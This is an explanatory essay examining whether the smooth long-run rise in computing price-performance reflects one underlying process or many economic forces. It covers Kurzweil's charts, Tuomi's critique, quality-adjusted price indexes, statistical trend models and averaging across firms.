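# Why computing price-performance trends look smooth: one underlying process or many economic forces

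## What is the regularity, and what are the rival explanations?

The price-performance of computing is the performance that one dollar buys, for instance operations per second per inflation-adjusted dollar. It has risen by many powers of ten since the age of mechanical calculators. Over long stretches it has risen by a nearly constant percentage a year, so its graph on a logarithmic scale looks nearly straight. Many people call this Moore's law, although Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, made a narrower claim. In 1965 he predicted that the number of components on the most cost-effective chip would double every year, and in 1975 he changed the interval to two years. Researchers who forecast technology now use the name for any exponential fall of cost with time. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, applied it in that sense to 53 technologies,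 including solar panels.

Meanwhile, the companies that make the hardware have gone through recessions, trade disputes and bankruptcies. People who have studied the trend disagree about why it looks so smooth despite these disruptions and, to some extent, about how smooth it is.

### Price-performance on a logarithmic scale

Comparing an adding machine with a modern processor requires a common measure of performance. The economist William Nordhaus (2002) developed one for 187 devices in *The Progress of Computing*. His unit is the ability to add twenty 32-bit numbers (about nine decimal digits each) in one second. He rated early machines by the time they needed for an addition, computers from the Second World War to about 1975 by a formula that combines speed with features such as memory and word length, and later computers by benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that testers time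 on each machine. Some of the comparisons are weak. For example, the tabulator that Herman Hollerith designed for the 1890 US census could count but not subtract or multiply.

Whatever the yardstick, the arithmetic of the straight line is the same. Take a price-performance of 100 operations per second per dollar that grows by 40 per cent a year:

| Year | Operations per second per dollar | Gain over the year before | Natural logarithm |
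|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | | 4.605 |
| 1 | 140 | 40 | 4.942 |
| 2 | 196 | 56 | 5.278 |
| 3 | 274 | 78 | 5.615 |
| 4 | 384 | 110 | 5.951 |

The yearly gains keep growing, so the curve bends upward on an ordinary graph, but the logarithm rises by the same 0.336 every year. In general, a quantity that starts at x₀ and grows at a constant yearly rate g reaches xₜ = x₀(1 + g)ᵗ after t years. Taking logarithms gives ln xₜ = ln x₀ + t·ln(1 + g), which is a straight line with slope ln(1 + g). The same growth looks straight on a logarithmic axis because equal ratios take up equal distances, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100.

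Two numbers describe such a series. The drift is the average yearly change in the logarithm, which is the slope of the line. Here it is 0.336, which corresponds to a doubling every 2.06 years. The volatility is the standard deviation of the yearly changes around the drift. It is zero in the table, but the logarithm of a real series might rise by 0.5 in one year and 0.2 in the next. Calling a series smooth means that its volatility is small compared with its drift.

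### Kurzweil's chart

The best-known picture of the trend comes from the American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) plots the speed per 1,000 constant dollars of 49 calculators and computers from throughout the twentieth century. The machines span five hardware technologies: electromechanical calculators, relay-based machines, vacuum tubes, separate transistors, and integrated circuits. Moore's law in the strict sense covers only integrated circuits, and Kurzweil argued that the rise had begun long before them.

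The points bent upward even on the logarithmic scale. Kurzweil put the doubling time at three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and one year by the time he wrote. He fitted a formula to the data, in which calculations per second per $1,000 equal 10 raised to the power (6.00 × 3.40^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00). The formula gives a hundred-thousandth of a calculation per second in 1900 and about 2.5 billion in 2000. The implied doubling time falls from just over four years in 1900 to 1.2 years in 2000.

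Kurzweil now describes the trend as roughly straight, with a doubling about every sixteen months. His updated chart in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) plots computations per second per constant dollar for the best machine of its day from 1939 to 2023. In an interview for Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he called the line "absolutely straight", running from 0.000007 calculations per second per dollar in 1939 to 135 billion. Those endpoints imply a doubling every eighteen or nineteen months on average. Under the 2001 formula, the doubling time would have fallen to eleven months by 2023. By his own figures, then, the acceleration he reported in 2001 did not continue at that pace.

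Steve Jurvetson, a venture capitalist, maintains another version of the chart. In his 2024 edition on steve.blog, which covers 128 years, he claims a 10²¹-fold gain, an average of one doubling every 22 months. The most recent change of technology on the chart is from graphics processors (GPUs), which do many calculations in parallel, to custom chips designed for neural networks. Each point is meant to be a frontier product, the machine with the best price-performance on sale at its date, and Jurvetson notes that thousands of lesser machines fall below the line and are not shown. The point at the top right is a prediction for 2026.

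Economists who measured the same thing by other means found the same huge rise, but a less even one. Nordhaus estimated growth of 30 to 35 per cent a year over the century as a whole, with perhaps a tenfold gain in the hundred years before the Second World War and close to 50 per cent a year from 1940 to 2002. The later version of his study, *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, reported "a major break in the trend around World War II". Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended his work to 2022 and found that the cost of computation was still falling fast, though more slowly since the mid-2010s. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, whose figures AI Impacts summarises, found that instructions per second per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years, with slower growth in the 1970s and 1980s. The rise is not in dispute, but it is more doubtful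 that a single trend line fits the whole period.

Forecasts depend heavily on the curve's shape. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a LessWrong post, compared a super-exponential curve with estimates from recent hardware, which put the doubling time at two to three years. From 2023 to 2030, a plain exponential gave roughly a tenfold improvement, while the super-exponential curve gave closer to a thousandfold. Commenters asked what theory could justify fitting a double exponential, and pointed to physical limits on how small transistors can get.

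### The puzzle and the gas analogy

In a talk, Kurzweil (2007) showed a chart of the average price of a transistor, a close relative of the century-long chart. He recalled that as a schoolboy he could pay forty dollars for a relay that did the work of one transistor, a thousand times slower. By 1968 a dollar bought one transistor, and by 2002 it bought ten million. He said one would expect such a curve to be jagged, since it sums up what millions of people did in thousands of companies and dozens of countries, through wars, recessions, stock-market flotations and accusations of dumping (selling abroad at unfairly low prices). Yet it looked "like the outputs of some table top experiment".

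He and others have given similar examples. The lecture summary in the Long Now Foundation's *Kurzweil's Law* (2005) notes that the dot-com boom and bust are not visible in his curve of American e-commerce revenue. Jurvetson writes in an earlier post on steve.blog that computer makers' revenues and profits swung wildly during the Great Depression and the World Wars, but the long-term trend held.

Kurzweil (2006) explained the smooth trend by analogy with thermodynamics. Nobody can predict the path of a single molecule in a gas, but the gas contains trillions of trillions of molecules, and its overall properties obey precise laws. In his view, technology likewise consists of many unpredictable projects whose combined result is predictable. He would therefore forecast what a given amount of computing will cost in a given year, but not which project will succeed.

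Kurzweil accepts that individual firms are disorderly and claims order only for the aggregate, so bankruptcies and trade wars are not evidence against his view. A smooth aggregate is not evidence against the economists either, because steady investment and competition could also produce one. "One underlying process" and "many economic forces" are therefore not strict opposites. The disagreement is over whether shocks to firms cancel out, as they do among molecules that are very numerous and roughly alike, and whether the remaining trend depends on economic conditions. Jurvetson thinks it does not, and calls the pace of progress "exogenous to the economy". The gas analogy cannot support that stronger claim, because the pressure of a gas is predictable but still changes when somebody heats the container.

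### Three questions and the candidate answers

The trend is hard to explain partly because talk of "the smooth curve" combines three separate questions. Why are the deviations from the trend so small? Why is the slope about 40 per cent a year rather than 4? And why has that slope lasted so long, even though each underlying technology eventually reached its limits?

An answer to one of these questions need not answer the others. Having many producers is not enough to create a trend. Coal also comes from many producers who have been through wars and recessions, yet Farmer and Lafond report that its inflation-adjusted price has moved within a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-term trend. The cost of nuclear electricity roughly doubled or tripled over the period they plotted, while solar modules have become cheaper by about 10 per cent a year since 1980. Averaging over producers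 might make any of these series smoother, but neither it nor the gas analogy can explain why one falls and another does not.

Kurzweil has other arguments for the slope and its persistence, which he tends to present as parts of a single law. He argues that better computers help engineers design the next generation, so progress reinforces itself. He also argues that when one technology nears its limit, another takes over. He still took the actual rate from the data, choosing the constants in his 2001 formula to match the machines on the chart.

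The main candidate explanations, including his, are these:

- Averaging: shocks to individual firms and products largely cancel in the total, which would account for small deviations and nothing else.
- Successive technologies: each follows an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then level as it reaches a ceiling, and a chain of such curves adds up to a long exponential.
- Learning and research: costs fall as producers gain experience and as research effort grows, so the slope depends on how fast production and research expand.
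- Industry planning: chip makers and their suppliers expected a certain pace and organised their work to meet it. Kurzweil quotes Randy Isaac, then head of basic science at IBM, for the view that Moore's law is "a set of industry expectations and goals".
- Selection and drawing: the choice of machines, of the performance measure and of a scale covering many powers of ten makes the record look more regular than it was.

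Several of these explanations could hold at once, and the evidence does not always separate them. Learning is the clearest example. It is usually described by Wright's law, under which unit cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. If production grows exponentially, Wright's law and Moore's law predict the same exponential fall in cost. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts from the two laws across many technologies and found that their errors mostly had the same sign and a similar size. Planning can explain at most the later part of the trend because, as Jurvetson points out, nobody who built a computer before Moore's 1965 paper knew of any curve to keep up with.

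### Two statistical models

Smoothness can mean two things, and two simple models from Farmer and Lafond distinguish them. Both models use the logarithm of cost per unit of performance. This cost is the reciprocal of price-performance, so its logarithm has the same slope as the logarithm of price-performance but with the opposite sign, and progress appears as a negative drift.

The trend-stationary process is

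yₜ = y₀ + μt + eₜ

Here yₜ is the logarithm of cost in year t, y₀ is the level of the trend line in year 0, μ is the drift, and eₜ is a random deviation that is drawn independently each year and does not shift the trend line.

The random walk with drift is

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here yₜ₋₁ is the logarithm of last year's cost, μ is again the drift, and nₜ is this year's random shock, whose standard deviation is the volatility. Each year's change is added to the previous year's value, and the series does not tend to return to a fixed trend line.

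Suppose that cost normally falls by 29 per cent a year (μ = −0.336) and that a shortage adds 0.2 to its logarithm in one year, which leaves it 22 per cent above where it would have been. If no new shock follows, cost returns to the old line the next year under the trend-stationary model, a drop of 41 per cent. Under the random walk it drops by the usual 29 per cent from the higher level, and every later cost is also 22 per cent higher than it would have been without the shortage. Because shocks accumulate in the random walk, its typical forecast error grows with the square root of the horizon. With a volatility of 0.2 and a drift known exactly, the error is 0.2 after one year, 0.4 after four and 0.8 after sixteen. Under the trend-stationary model it is the same at every horizon. Farmer and Lafond favour the random walk, largely because it forecast better in their tests.

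In Kurzweil's analogy, the random walk describes a single molecule. Whether it also describes the aggregate is an empirical question that is hard to settle by eye on a chart covering fifteen or twenty powers of ten. Neither model explains μ, which both treat as a constant. The wartime break that Nordhaus found and the recent slowdown in Coyle and Hampton's series both look like changes in μ. Farmer and Lafond suspect that a constant rate is a fair approximation only over spans of fifty years or less.

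## Is the curve as smooth as it looks?

A chart can look smooth because of how it was compiled. In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), Ilkka Tuomi checked the popular versions of the law against published figures and concluded that it had never been valid. Kurzweil published a reply in 2003.

### All of Intel's processors, or only the best

Charts of Moore's law usually show a few well-known processors. Tuomi instead plotted every processor Intel listed, from the first in 1971 to the Pentium III and Celeron of the late 1990s, and fitted exponentials to successive stretches of the data. The number of transistors doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, about every 33 months after Intel introduced the 80386 family, and about every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families. Over ten years, the first rate gives a 44-fold increase, the second a twelvefold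 increase and the third a less than fivefold increase.

Kurzweil replied that only the best product at each date belongs on the chart, that Tuomi's stretches are themselves exponential, and that his own exponential fit had an R² of 0.9873. (R² is the share of the variation in the data that a fitted line accounts for, so a perfect fit scores 1.)

Kurzweil has the better case on the choice of products, at least for the question he was asking. Someone who wants to know how much computing a dollar can buy can ignore slower machines sold at the same time. Intel sold the 80386 in at least ten varieties, some built for speed and others for low cost or low power consumption, and it released eighteen versions of the Pentium II. The release of a cheap laptop chip does not mean that the technology has got worse. Such variants probably also flatten Tuomi's slopes, because a new version of an old design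 adds a later data point with about the same number of transistors.

The endpoints support Kurzweil too. The transistor count rose from 2,250 in 1971 to 42 million in the Pentium 4 of 2000, which is one doubling every 24.5 months, very close to Moore's two years. But if the trend slowed as much as Tuomi found, the count must then have caught up rapidly, and much of that gain came from adding memory to the chip. Intel had begun to put cache, a small fast memory, on the same piece of silicon as the processor, and memory packs transistors more densely than logic does. The Celeron of June 1998 had 7.5 million transistors. A version that Intel released a couple of months later had 19 million, and the extra ones were memory.

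The objection that each stretch is itself exponential is true but weak. Tuomi had fitted exponentials to the stretches, and almost any gradual rise looks straight on a logarithmic scale over a short enough period. A forecaster needs a single rate that lasts. In *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber attribute much of the disagreement to the word "exponential", which Tuomi used strictly and Kurzweil very loosely.

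Kurzweil also accused Tuomi of trying to prove that progress was linear, which Tuomi had not claimed. To counter that view, Kurzweil compared a computer he had used at MIT in 1967, which cost several million dollars and ran a quarter of a million instructions per second, with one he had recently bought for $2,000, which ran a billion. The comparison shows that price-performance improved several million-fold, but not that it improved steadily, since a straight line fits any two points.

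### What to count, and when

Tuomi points out that by 1975 Moore had switched from tracking the most cost-effective chips to tracking the most complex ones in existence. In a 1979 paper, Moore called the curve a limit, and most of the Intel chips he plotted, which dated from 1977 and 1978, fell below it by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

How well the data seemed to confirm Moore's first forecast depended heavily on the choice of chip. He had predicted 65,000 components on a chip by 1975. His example for that year was a new Intel memory chip that stored 16,384 bits. According to Tuomi, Moore plotted it at about 32,000 components but used 64,000 in his calculations. In IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*, the lithography specialist Chris Mack accepts the figure of 32,000 and considers the forecast very nearly right because it was off by only a factor of two. Intel soon dropped the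 memory chip. Intel's 8080 processor, from about the same time, had 4,500 transistors, so a chart of processors would have shown about a seventh of the 32,000 that Moore plotted.

Memory and logic then kept improving at different rates. Mack puts the doubling time at about two years for logic chips and about 18 months for memory. At those rates, memory improves 32 times as much as logic over thirty years.

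Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes per second, rose exponentially until 2004 and then stalled. Kurzweil's 2005 book charted it through 2016 using an industry projection from 2002, but actual speeds fell well short. Muehlhauser and Rieber found that growth in working memory per dollar had also slowed, while computations per dollar had stayed on their exponential trend. They think it is reasonable to focus on computations per dollar because that is what buyers care about. Still, someone who chooses a measure in hindsight because it kept growing will find a straighter line than someone who chose it beforehand.

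The date assigned to each chip matters as much as the measure used. A memory chip stays on sale for about a decade, and its price falls steeply over that time. Tuomi's example is the 16-kilobit DRAM, which was available in 1976 but reached its peak shipments in 1983. The later date arguably fits Moore's original criterion better, since high volume goes with low cost. With a doubling every two years, moving a point by seven years has the same effect as changing its value elevenfold. The industry's roadmap distinguished four dates for each chip: demonstration, market introduction, volume production and lowest cost. For the one-gigabit DRAM, the first date was 1997 and the third was expected to be 2003.

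Dating every chip by the same rule mostly shifts the whole line sideways without changing its slope. Mixing rules is riskier because it lets a chart maker move a stray point closer to the line by choosing another date for it. Tuomi observed that most makers of Moore's law charts do not specify how they dated the chips, but he did not show that anyone had chosen dates to improve the fit.

### How picking the frontier removes scatter

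A chart of frontier products leaves out most of the market by design. The LessWrong post *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* extended Kurzweil's old plot to 2023 by adding a single graphics card, AMD's RX 7600, which offered 21.4 trillion operations per second for $269.99. By contrast, *Trends in GPU price-performance* plotted many cards, and a reader pointed out that they scattered by more than a factor of ten, although the text gave the doubling time to three significant figures.

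A frontier looks smooth partly for a statistical reason, because the best of many products varies less than a typical one. Suppose 100 products are on sale each year, and the natural logarithms of their price-performance scatter independently around a common average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. A product picked at random will typically differ from the average by a factor of about 1.6. The best of the 100 lies well above the average, but its position varies from year to year with a standard deviation of only about 0.21, a factor of 1.2. This smoothing applies only to scatter among products, so a shock that raises the price of all of them moves the frontier as much as it moves the average.

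Some charts remove even those shocks. HolonIQ's *Computing efficiency has halved every 1.5 years over the last 60 years* (2023) reproduces John McCallum's compilation of memory and storage prices and gives for each year the lowest price recorded up to then, so the series can never rise. If the lowest prices in four successive years were 100, 70, 90 and 60, the chart would show 100, 70, 70 and 60, and the 29 per cent rise in the third year would appear as no change.

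A chart of the best price ever reached is useful for showing what the technology can do, but it is a poor way to tell whether wars, shortages and recessions affected buyers, because plotting only the best prices leaves out much of the evidence.

### Price indexes that correct for quality

To measure how prices changed across the market, economists have to include ordinary products and adjust for improvements in them. Without that adjustment, computer prices hardly fell. According to figures Tuomi cites, the median price of a desktop computer in the United States roughly doubled between 1976 and 1990, and by 1999 had fallen back to about its 1978 level.

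There are two common ways to build a quality-adjusted price index. A matched-model index tracks the price of the same product from one period to the next. A hedonic index uses a statistical model to estimate how price depends on features such as speed and memory, and then calculates how the price of a fixed set of features has changed.

Chip price indexes are much less even than a frontier chart. Tuomi cites indexes by Bruce Grimm of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, in which memory prices fell by about 41 per cent a year in the late 1970s but by only about 19 per cent a year from 1986 to 1996. Microprocessor prices fell by an average of 35 per cent a year between 1985 and 1996, but by 12 per cent in 1988 and 66 per cent in 1995. In logarithms, the falls in those two years were 0.13 and 1.08, against an average of 0.43, so the swings are too large relative to the average for the series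 to be smooth.

Tuomi used similar data to dispute the popular claim that the cost of computing halves every 18 months, but he miscalculated the halving time. An index for desktop computers fell by 41 per cent a year from 1994 to 1999. He converted this into a halving every 24 months, which is actually the doubling time for a quantity growing by 41 per cent a year. A price falling at that rate halves in 16 months, so on this index the popular claim was true in the late 1990s. The same correction makes the trend look less steady than Tuomi reported, with the halving time dropping from 42 months before 1989 to 20 and then 16.

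Nordhaus measured performance directly, so he didn't have to estimate the value of individual features. The later version of his study covers 253 devices. He found that prices had fallen much faster by his method than in official statistics. Performance had improved since the days of manual calculation by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the standard he used. His series leaves out the cost and benefits of software and data transmission.

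AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) reports that an earlier version of the study put growth at 55 per cent a year from 1940, but the rate varied widely between decades. It was less than 30 per cent a year in the 1960s and 1970s and about 80 per cent after 1980. Other long-run datasets give a broadly similar average for instructions per second per dollar, but two of the four that AI Impacts compared rely on the same collection of data on machines, compiled by the roboticist Hans Moravec, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

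### Why official chip prices seemed to stop falling

In the early 2010s, the official US price index for microprocessors seemed to show that the long fall in prices was almost over. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) argued in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* that most of this apparent slowdown came from how the index was constructed.

The official index uses the matched-model method. Suppose a chip costs $300, and a year later the maker launches another that is 40 per cent faster for the same price. If the maker cuts the old chip to $214 to keep it competitive, the index correctly falls by 29 per cent. If the old chip's list price stays at $300, the index does not move, although a buyer now gets 40 per cent more speed for the money.

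Byrne and colleagues found that Intel cut the list price of every desktop processor introduced in 2000 and 2001 within a year of its launch. It did the same for about 60 per cent of processors introduced between 2004 and 2009, and for about 20 per cent of later ones. Intel may have stopped discounting most old chips, or it may have given discounts privately without changing its list prices. Outsiders cannot tell which, because Intel does not publish what its customers pay for each chip.

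Byrne and colleagues therefore built a hedonic index based on measured performance. From 2009 to 2013 it fell by 42 per cent a year, while the official index fell by 6 per cent. When they measured quality by technical features such as clock speed instead, the price decline slowed sharply after 2004, much as it did in the official index, because Intel was by then raising performance through multiple cores and better designs.

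Their case against the official figure is strong, but the 42 per cent is less secure. They also report that list prices of newly introduced chips fell by 11 per cent a year over 2000–2013, and that performance rose by 29 per cent a year over 2004–2013. Together, these rates imply that the price of performance fell by about 31 per cent a year, although the periods do not quite match. According to Newswise's *New Study Suggests That Rapid Innovation in Semiconductors Provides Hope*, the economists also acknowledged that, if processors were still getting cheaper so quickly, it was unclear why official computer prices were not falling as fast. They suspected that the computer index had measurement problems too.

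Even a price index that corrects perfectly for quality reflects more than technology. Aizcorbe (2002), in *Why Are Semiconductor Prices Falling So Fast?*, found that Intel's markups on microprocessors had shrunk substantially, so some of the rapid fall in prices in the 1990s may have come from lower profit margins.

The table compares the main series. The figures in brackets show how many months a price would take to halve, or performance to double, at the given rate.

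| Series | Yearly change | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar, all computers | under +30% in the 1960s and 1970s (over 31 months); about +80% from 1980 to 2001 (14) | AI Impacts, on Nordhaus |
| Memory-chip prices | −41% in 1974–79 (16 months); −37% in 1980–85 (18); −19% in 1986–96 (39) | Tuomi |
| Desktop computer prices | −18% in 1976–89 (42 months); −34% in 1989–94 (20); −41% in 1994–99 (16) | Tuomi |
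| Microprocessor performance | +60% in 1990–2000 (18 months); +41% in 2000–04 (24); +29% in 2004–13 (33) | Byrne and colleagues |
| Microprocessor prices, hedonic index | −42% in 2009–13 (15 months) | Byrne and colleagues |
| Microprocessor prices, official index | −6% in 2009–13 (134 months) | Byrne and colleagues |

All of these series improved over every period listed, and in most of them the rate changed by a factor of two or more. The changes came at different times. Memory prices began to fall more slowly in the mid-1980s, shortly before desktop computer prices began to fall faster. Some of the unevenness is probably measurement error. For 1995 to 1999, different methods of constructing a personal computer price index gave results ranging from a price rise to a fall of more than 30 per cent a year.

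### Conflicting data on recent hardware

Katja Grace (2017), of the research project AI Impacts, wanted to know whether hardware was still getting cheaper at its usual pace. She found "conflicting numbers everywhere", and resolving one error often led to several more.

The full investigation, AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing* (2017), describes where the conflicts came from. Some sources gave operations per second without explaining how they were measured. Others gave a theoretical peak, which is higher than any real program achieves. Results from different versions of the same benchmark, Geekbench, differed by a factor of five. Many machines had no launch price on record. The researchers checked for mistakes when a result looked unbelievable, and they warned that the remaining mistakes would therefore tend to favour believable results. The same bias could affect any long-run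 chart. If its maker double-checks only the points far from the line, the data will fit the line more closely than they should.

The frontier was hard to identify. In price and performance records from the benchmarking firm PassMark, the cheapest graphics processors for a given performance appeared and disappeared erratically. AI Impacts took them for errors or quirks and used the 95th percentile of the top 50 instead. That series fitted an exponential well and improved tenfold in about 12 years. Theoretical performance at launch prices improved tenfold in 10 to 16 years. The trend over the previous quarter-century had been a tenfold improvement about every four years.

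Performance per dollar for double-precision arithmetic, which uses twice as many bits for each number as single precision, got markedly worse over five years. AI Impacts set this result aside, reasonably guessing that chip makers were giving up double precision in favour of the single precision their customers wanted.

The slowdown is also hard to date. AI Impacts found no further slowing between 2011 and 2017, so on its data progress was already slow by 2011. Coyle and Hampton, who allowed for new types of chip and for cloud computing, put the slowdown in the mid-2010s and not earlier. Estimates of the rate of progress differ too. The PassMark trend for graphics processors amounts to a gain in performance per dollar of about 21 per cent a year, while the hedonic index of Byrne and colleagues for desktop processors implies about 72 per cent a year for 2009–2013. The products differ and the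 years only partly overlap, but a gap that large leaves the recent slope of the overall trend very uncertain.

### How a long chart hides large errors

Grace suggested that charts drawn from such poor data can still be convincing because the trend covers such a large range. If it covers ten or fifteen powers of ten, each point can be wrong by a factor of a thousand and the rise will still be obvious. But over a few years, errors that large could hide a roughly threefold improvement.

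Errors much smaller than a thousandfold are barely visible. A machine with a third of the expected price-performance lies 0.48 powers of ten below the trend line. On a chart that covers 21 powers of ten, like Jurvetson's, that is 2.3 per cent of the height, or about 4.5 millimetres if the chart is 20 centimetres tall. If the same height covered only three powers of ten, the gap would be more than three centimetres. The gap matters to a buyer with a fixed budget, who gets a third of the expected computing. At 40 per cent growth a year, that shortfall equals more than three years of progress.

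### Why a high R² proves little

A series can have an R² as high as Kurzweil's 0.9873 even if shocks to it never fade, so that figure doesn't settle whether the curve is smooth. This can happen, for example, if the logarithm of price-performance follows a random walk with drift μ and volatility σ.

R² compares two quantities: the variation around the fitted line and the total variation in the data. Over T years, the trend alone spreads the logarithm evenly over a range of μT. Values spread evenly over a range L have a variance of L²/12, so the trend contributes

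μ²T²/12

The accumulated shocks have a variance of σ²t after t years, which averages σ²T/2 over the whole period. A fitted line absorbs part of this, because whoever fits it chooses its level and slope after seeing the data. Choosing the best level removes σ²T/3 on average, and choosing the best slope removes another σ²T/10. What remains around the line is

σ²T/2 − σ²T/3 − σ²T/10 = σ²T/15

When the shocks are small beside the trend, the total variation is roughly that of the trend alone. Dividing the remainder by it gives

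1 − R² ≈ (σ²T/15) / (μ²T²/12) = 0.8σ²/(μ²T)

The approximation holds when σ²/(μ²T) is small. Suppose μ = 0.35, close to the 34 per cent annual growth in transistors per processor between 1971 and 2000 given in *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age*. If σ = 0.3, a typical shock permanently raises price-performance by about a third or lowers it by about a quarter. Over 26 years, 1 − R² is about 0.8 × 0.09 / (0.1225 × 26) = 0.023, so R² is about 0.98.

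A longer record makes R² look even better while the errors get worse:

| Length of record | R² | Typical distance from the fitted line | Typical error of a forecast made at the start, with the drift known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 years | 0.977 | factor of 1.5 | factor of 4.6 |
| 100 years | 0.994 | factor of 2.2 | factor of 20 |

R² rises as the period gets longer because the trend's contribution to the variance grows with the square of the period's length, while the shocks' contribution grows only in proportion to the length. Forecast errors are much larger than the distances from the fitted line because a forecaster cannot adjust the line after seeing the outcomes.

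R² also doesn't show whether shocks are permanent or temporary. A trend-stationary series would also have an R² of about 0.98 over 26 years if its deviations had a standard deviation of 0.4. A random walk with the same drift and a volatility of about 0.22 would, on average, produce Kurzweil's 0.9873 over the same period. A forecast of that random walk, even with exactly the right drift, would typically be wrong by a factor of two after ten years.

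## Can averaging over many firms and products make the curve smooth?

A country's productivity changes fairly smoothly from year to year, although productivity in individual firms fluctuates a lot. The standard explanation, which Marginal Revolution's *Is Real Business Cycle Theory Dead?* (2009) recounts, is similar to Kurzweil's gas analogy. When independent shocks hit many firms, the good and bad shocks largely cancel because of the law of large numbers. How much they cancel depends on how many firms there are, how unequal they are in size, and how often the same event hits several at once.

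### The variance of a weighted average

Suppose that firm i has a share sᵢ of the market, and that the shares add up to 1. In a given year the logarithm of each firm's price-performance rises by μ + εᵢ, where μ is the drift and εᵢ is a random shock with standard deviation σ. The shocks to any two firms have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always move together. The share-weighted average for the market is

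G = Σsᵢ(μ + εᵢ) = μ + Σsᵢεᵢ

The variance of a sum equals the variances of its terms plus the covariances of all the pairs. Firm i contributes sᵢ²σ², and each pair of different firms i and j contributes sᵢsⱼρσ², counted once in each order:

Var(G) = σ²Σsᵢ² + ρσ²Σsᵢsⱼ (i ≠ j)

The sum of squared shares, Σsᵢ², is the Herfindahl index H. It equals 1 for a monopoly and 1/N for N equal firms. Because the shares add up to 1, the square of their sum is also 1, and that square consists of H plus all the products sᵢsⱼ. Those products therefore add up to 1 − H, which gives

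Var(G) = σ²[H + ρ(1 − H)] = σ²[(1 − ρ)H + ρ]

The term (1 − ρ)H shrinks as the market divides among more firms. The ρ that follows it does not shrink at all. With σ = 30 per cent a year, the formula gives these results:

| Firms | ρ | Volatility of the average | Typical forecast error after 16 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 equal | 0 | 3.0% | factor of 1.13 |
| 3 equal | 0 | 17.3% | factor of 2.0 |
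| 100 equal | 0.2 | 13.7% | factor of 1.7 |
| 10,000 equal | 0.2 | 13.4% | factor of 1.7 |
| 3 equal | 0.2 | 20.5% | factor of 2.3 |

The last column assumes that shocks are permanent and that the forecaster knows the drift exactly. A correlation of only 0.2 undoes most of the benefit of having 100 firms, and adding another 9,900 barely helps.

The 30 per cent figure is an illustration. In *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, Xavier Gabaix (2011) cites estimates of 30 to 50 per cent a year for the volatility of sales and employment at individual plants, and finds about 12 per cent for the 100 largest American firms. Sales are also different from price-performance. But the volatility of the average is proportional to σ, so the comparisons hold whatever its value. Averaging three independent firms leaves 58 per cent of a single firm's volatility, and averaging 100 firms with a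 correlation of 0.2 leaves 46 per cent.

Averaging does not change the slope, as the trendless price of coal suggested. The mean of G is μ, the same as for each firm, or the share-weighted average of the firms' drifts if they differ.

The famous charts probably don't need much averaging to look as smooth as they do, either. The average of three independent firms with 30 per cent shocks is already steadier than the random walk that would match Kurzweil's R². Each point on Kurzweil's price-performance chart is a single machine, so any averaging has to happen among the machine's parts and the many small improvements that went into them.

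### Where the gas analogy fails

Averaging can smooth out the stock-market flotations on Kurzweil's list of disturbances, since each concerns one company. A dumping dispute can hit every maker in a country, and a war or a recession hits most of the industry, so these shocks belong largely in the ρ term. If computing passed through the Great Depression undisturbed, something other than independent shocks cancelling out must have protected it.

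There are also far fewer firms than molecules. For N independent molecules, the relative fluctuation of a total is on the order of 1/√N, so for a trillion trillion molecules it is about one part in a trillion. With σ = 30 per cent, it would take 900 equal and fully independent firms to reduce volatility to 1 per cent, and 90,000 to reduce it to 0.1 per cent.

Gas molecules also obey conservation laws. When two of them collide, one gains the energy that the other loses, so collisions don't change the total energy of an isolated gas. Market shares are similar, because one firm can gain a percentage point only if others lose it. If price-performance worked like that, even a small market could be perfectly steady. The formula gives a variance of zero for N equal firms when ρ = −1/(N − 1), which is a correlation of −0.5 for three firms.

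Unlike market shares, prices and output have no fixed total, and all firms' prices can rise together. Gabaix found that growth rates among the largest American firms had slightly positive correlations, between 0.02 and 0.07. In DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, changes that affect all firms can be much larger than shifts in share between them. According to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*, the share of the Korean maker SK hynix fell from 39 per cent in the second quarter of 2025 to 25 per cent a year later. The market grew by 385 per cent over the same year, so the revenue of the firm that lost the most share still roughly tripled.

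Gabaix gives a simple example of how to tell a firm's own shock from a common one. Suppose one firm produces half of a country's output and a million tiny firms produce the rest. Output grows by 3 per cent, because the big firm grew by 6 per cent and the small ones by about zero on average. A common shock of 3 per cent could explain this only if the million small firms also had independent shocks averaging −3 per cent, which is extremely unlikely, so the growth must have come from the big firm. For memory chips, the same reasoning points to a common shock. In the second quarter of 2026, revenue rose by 38 to 168 per cent at all seven makers listed in Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026), which independent shocks would be very unlikely to produce.

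Part of the correlation arises because firms, unlike gas molecules, act strategically. Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* explains that high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked DRAM used in AI chips, sells for roughly 30 per cent more than ordinary DRAM and needs the same silicon wafers. Suppliers have therefore moved production towards HBM. Each firm had good reason to do so, but because they all did, ordinary memory became scarcer. Nobody holds chip demand or export rules constant, either, the way a physicist can hold the temperature and volume of a gas constant.

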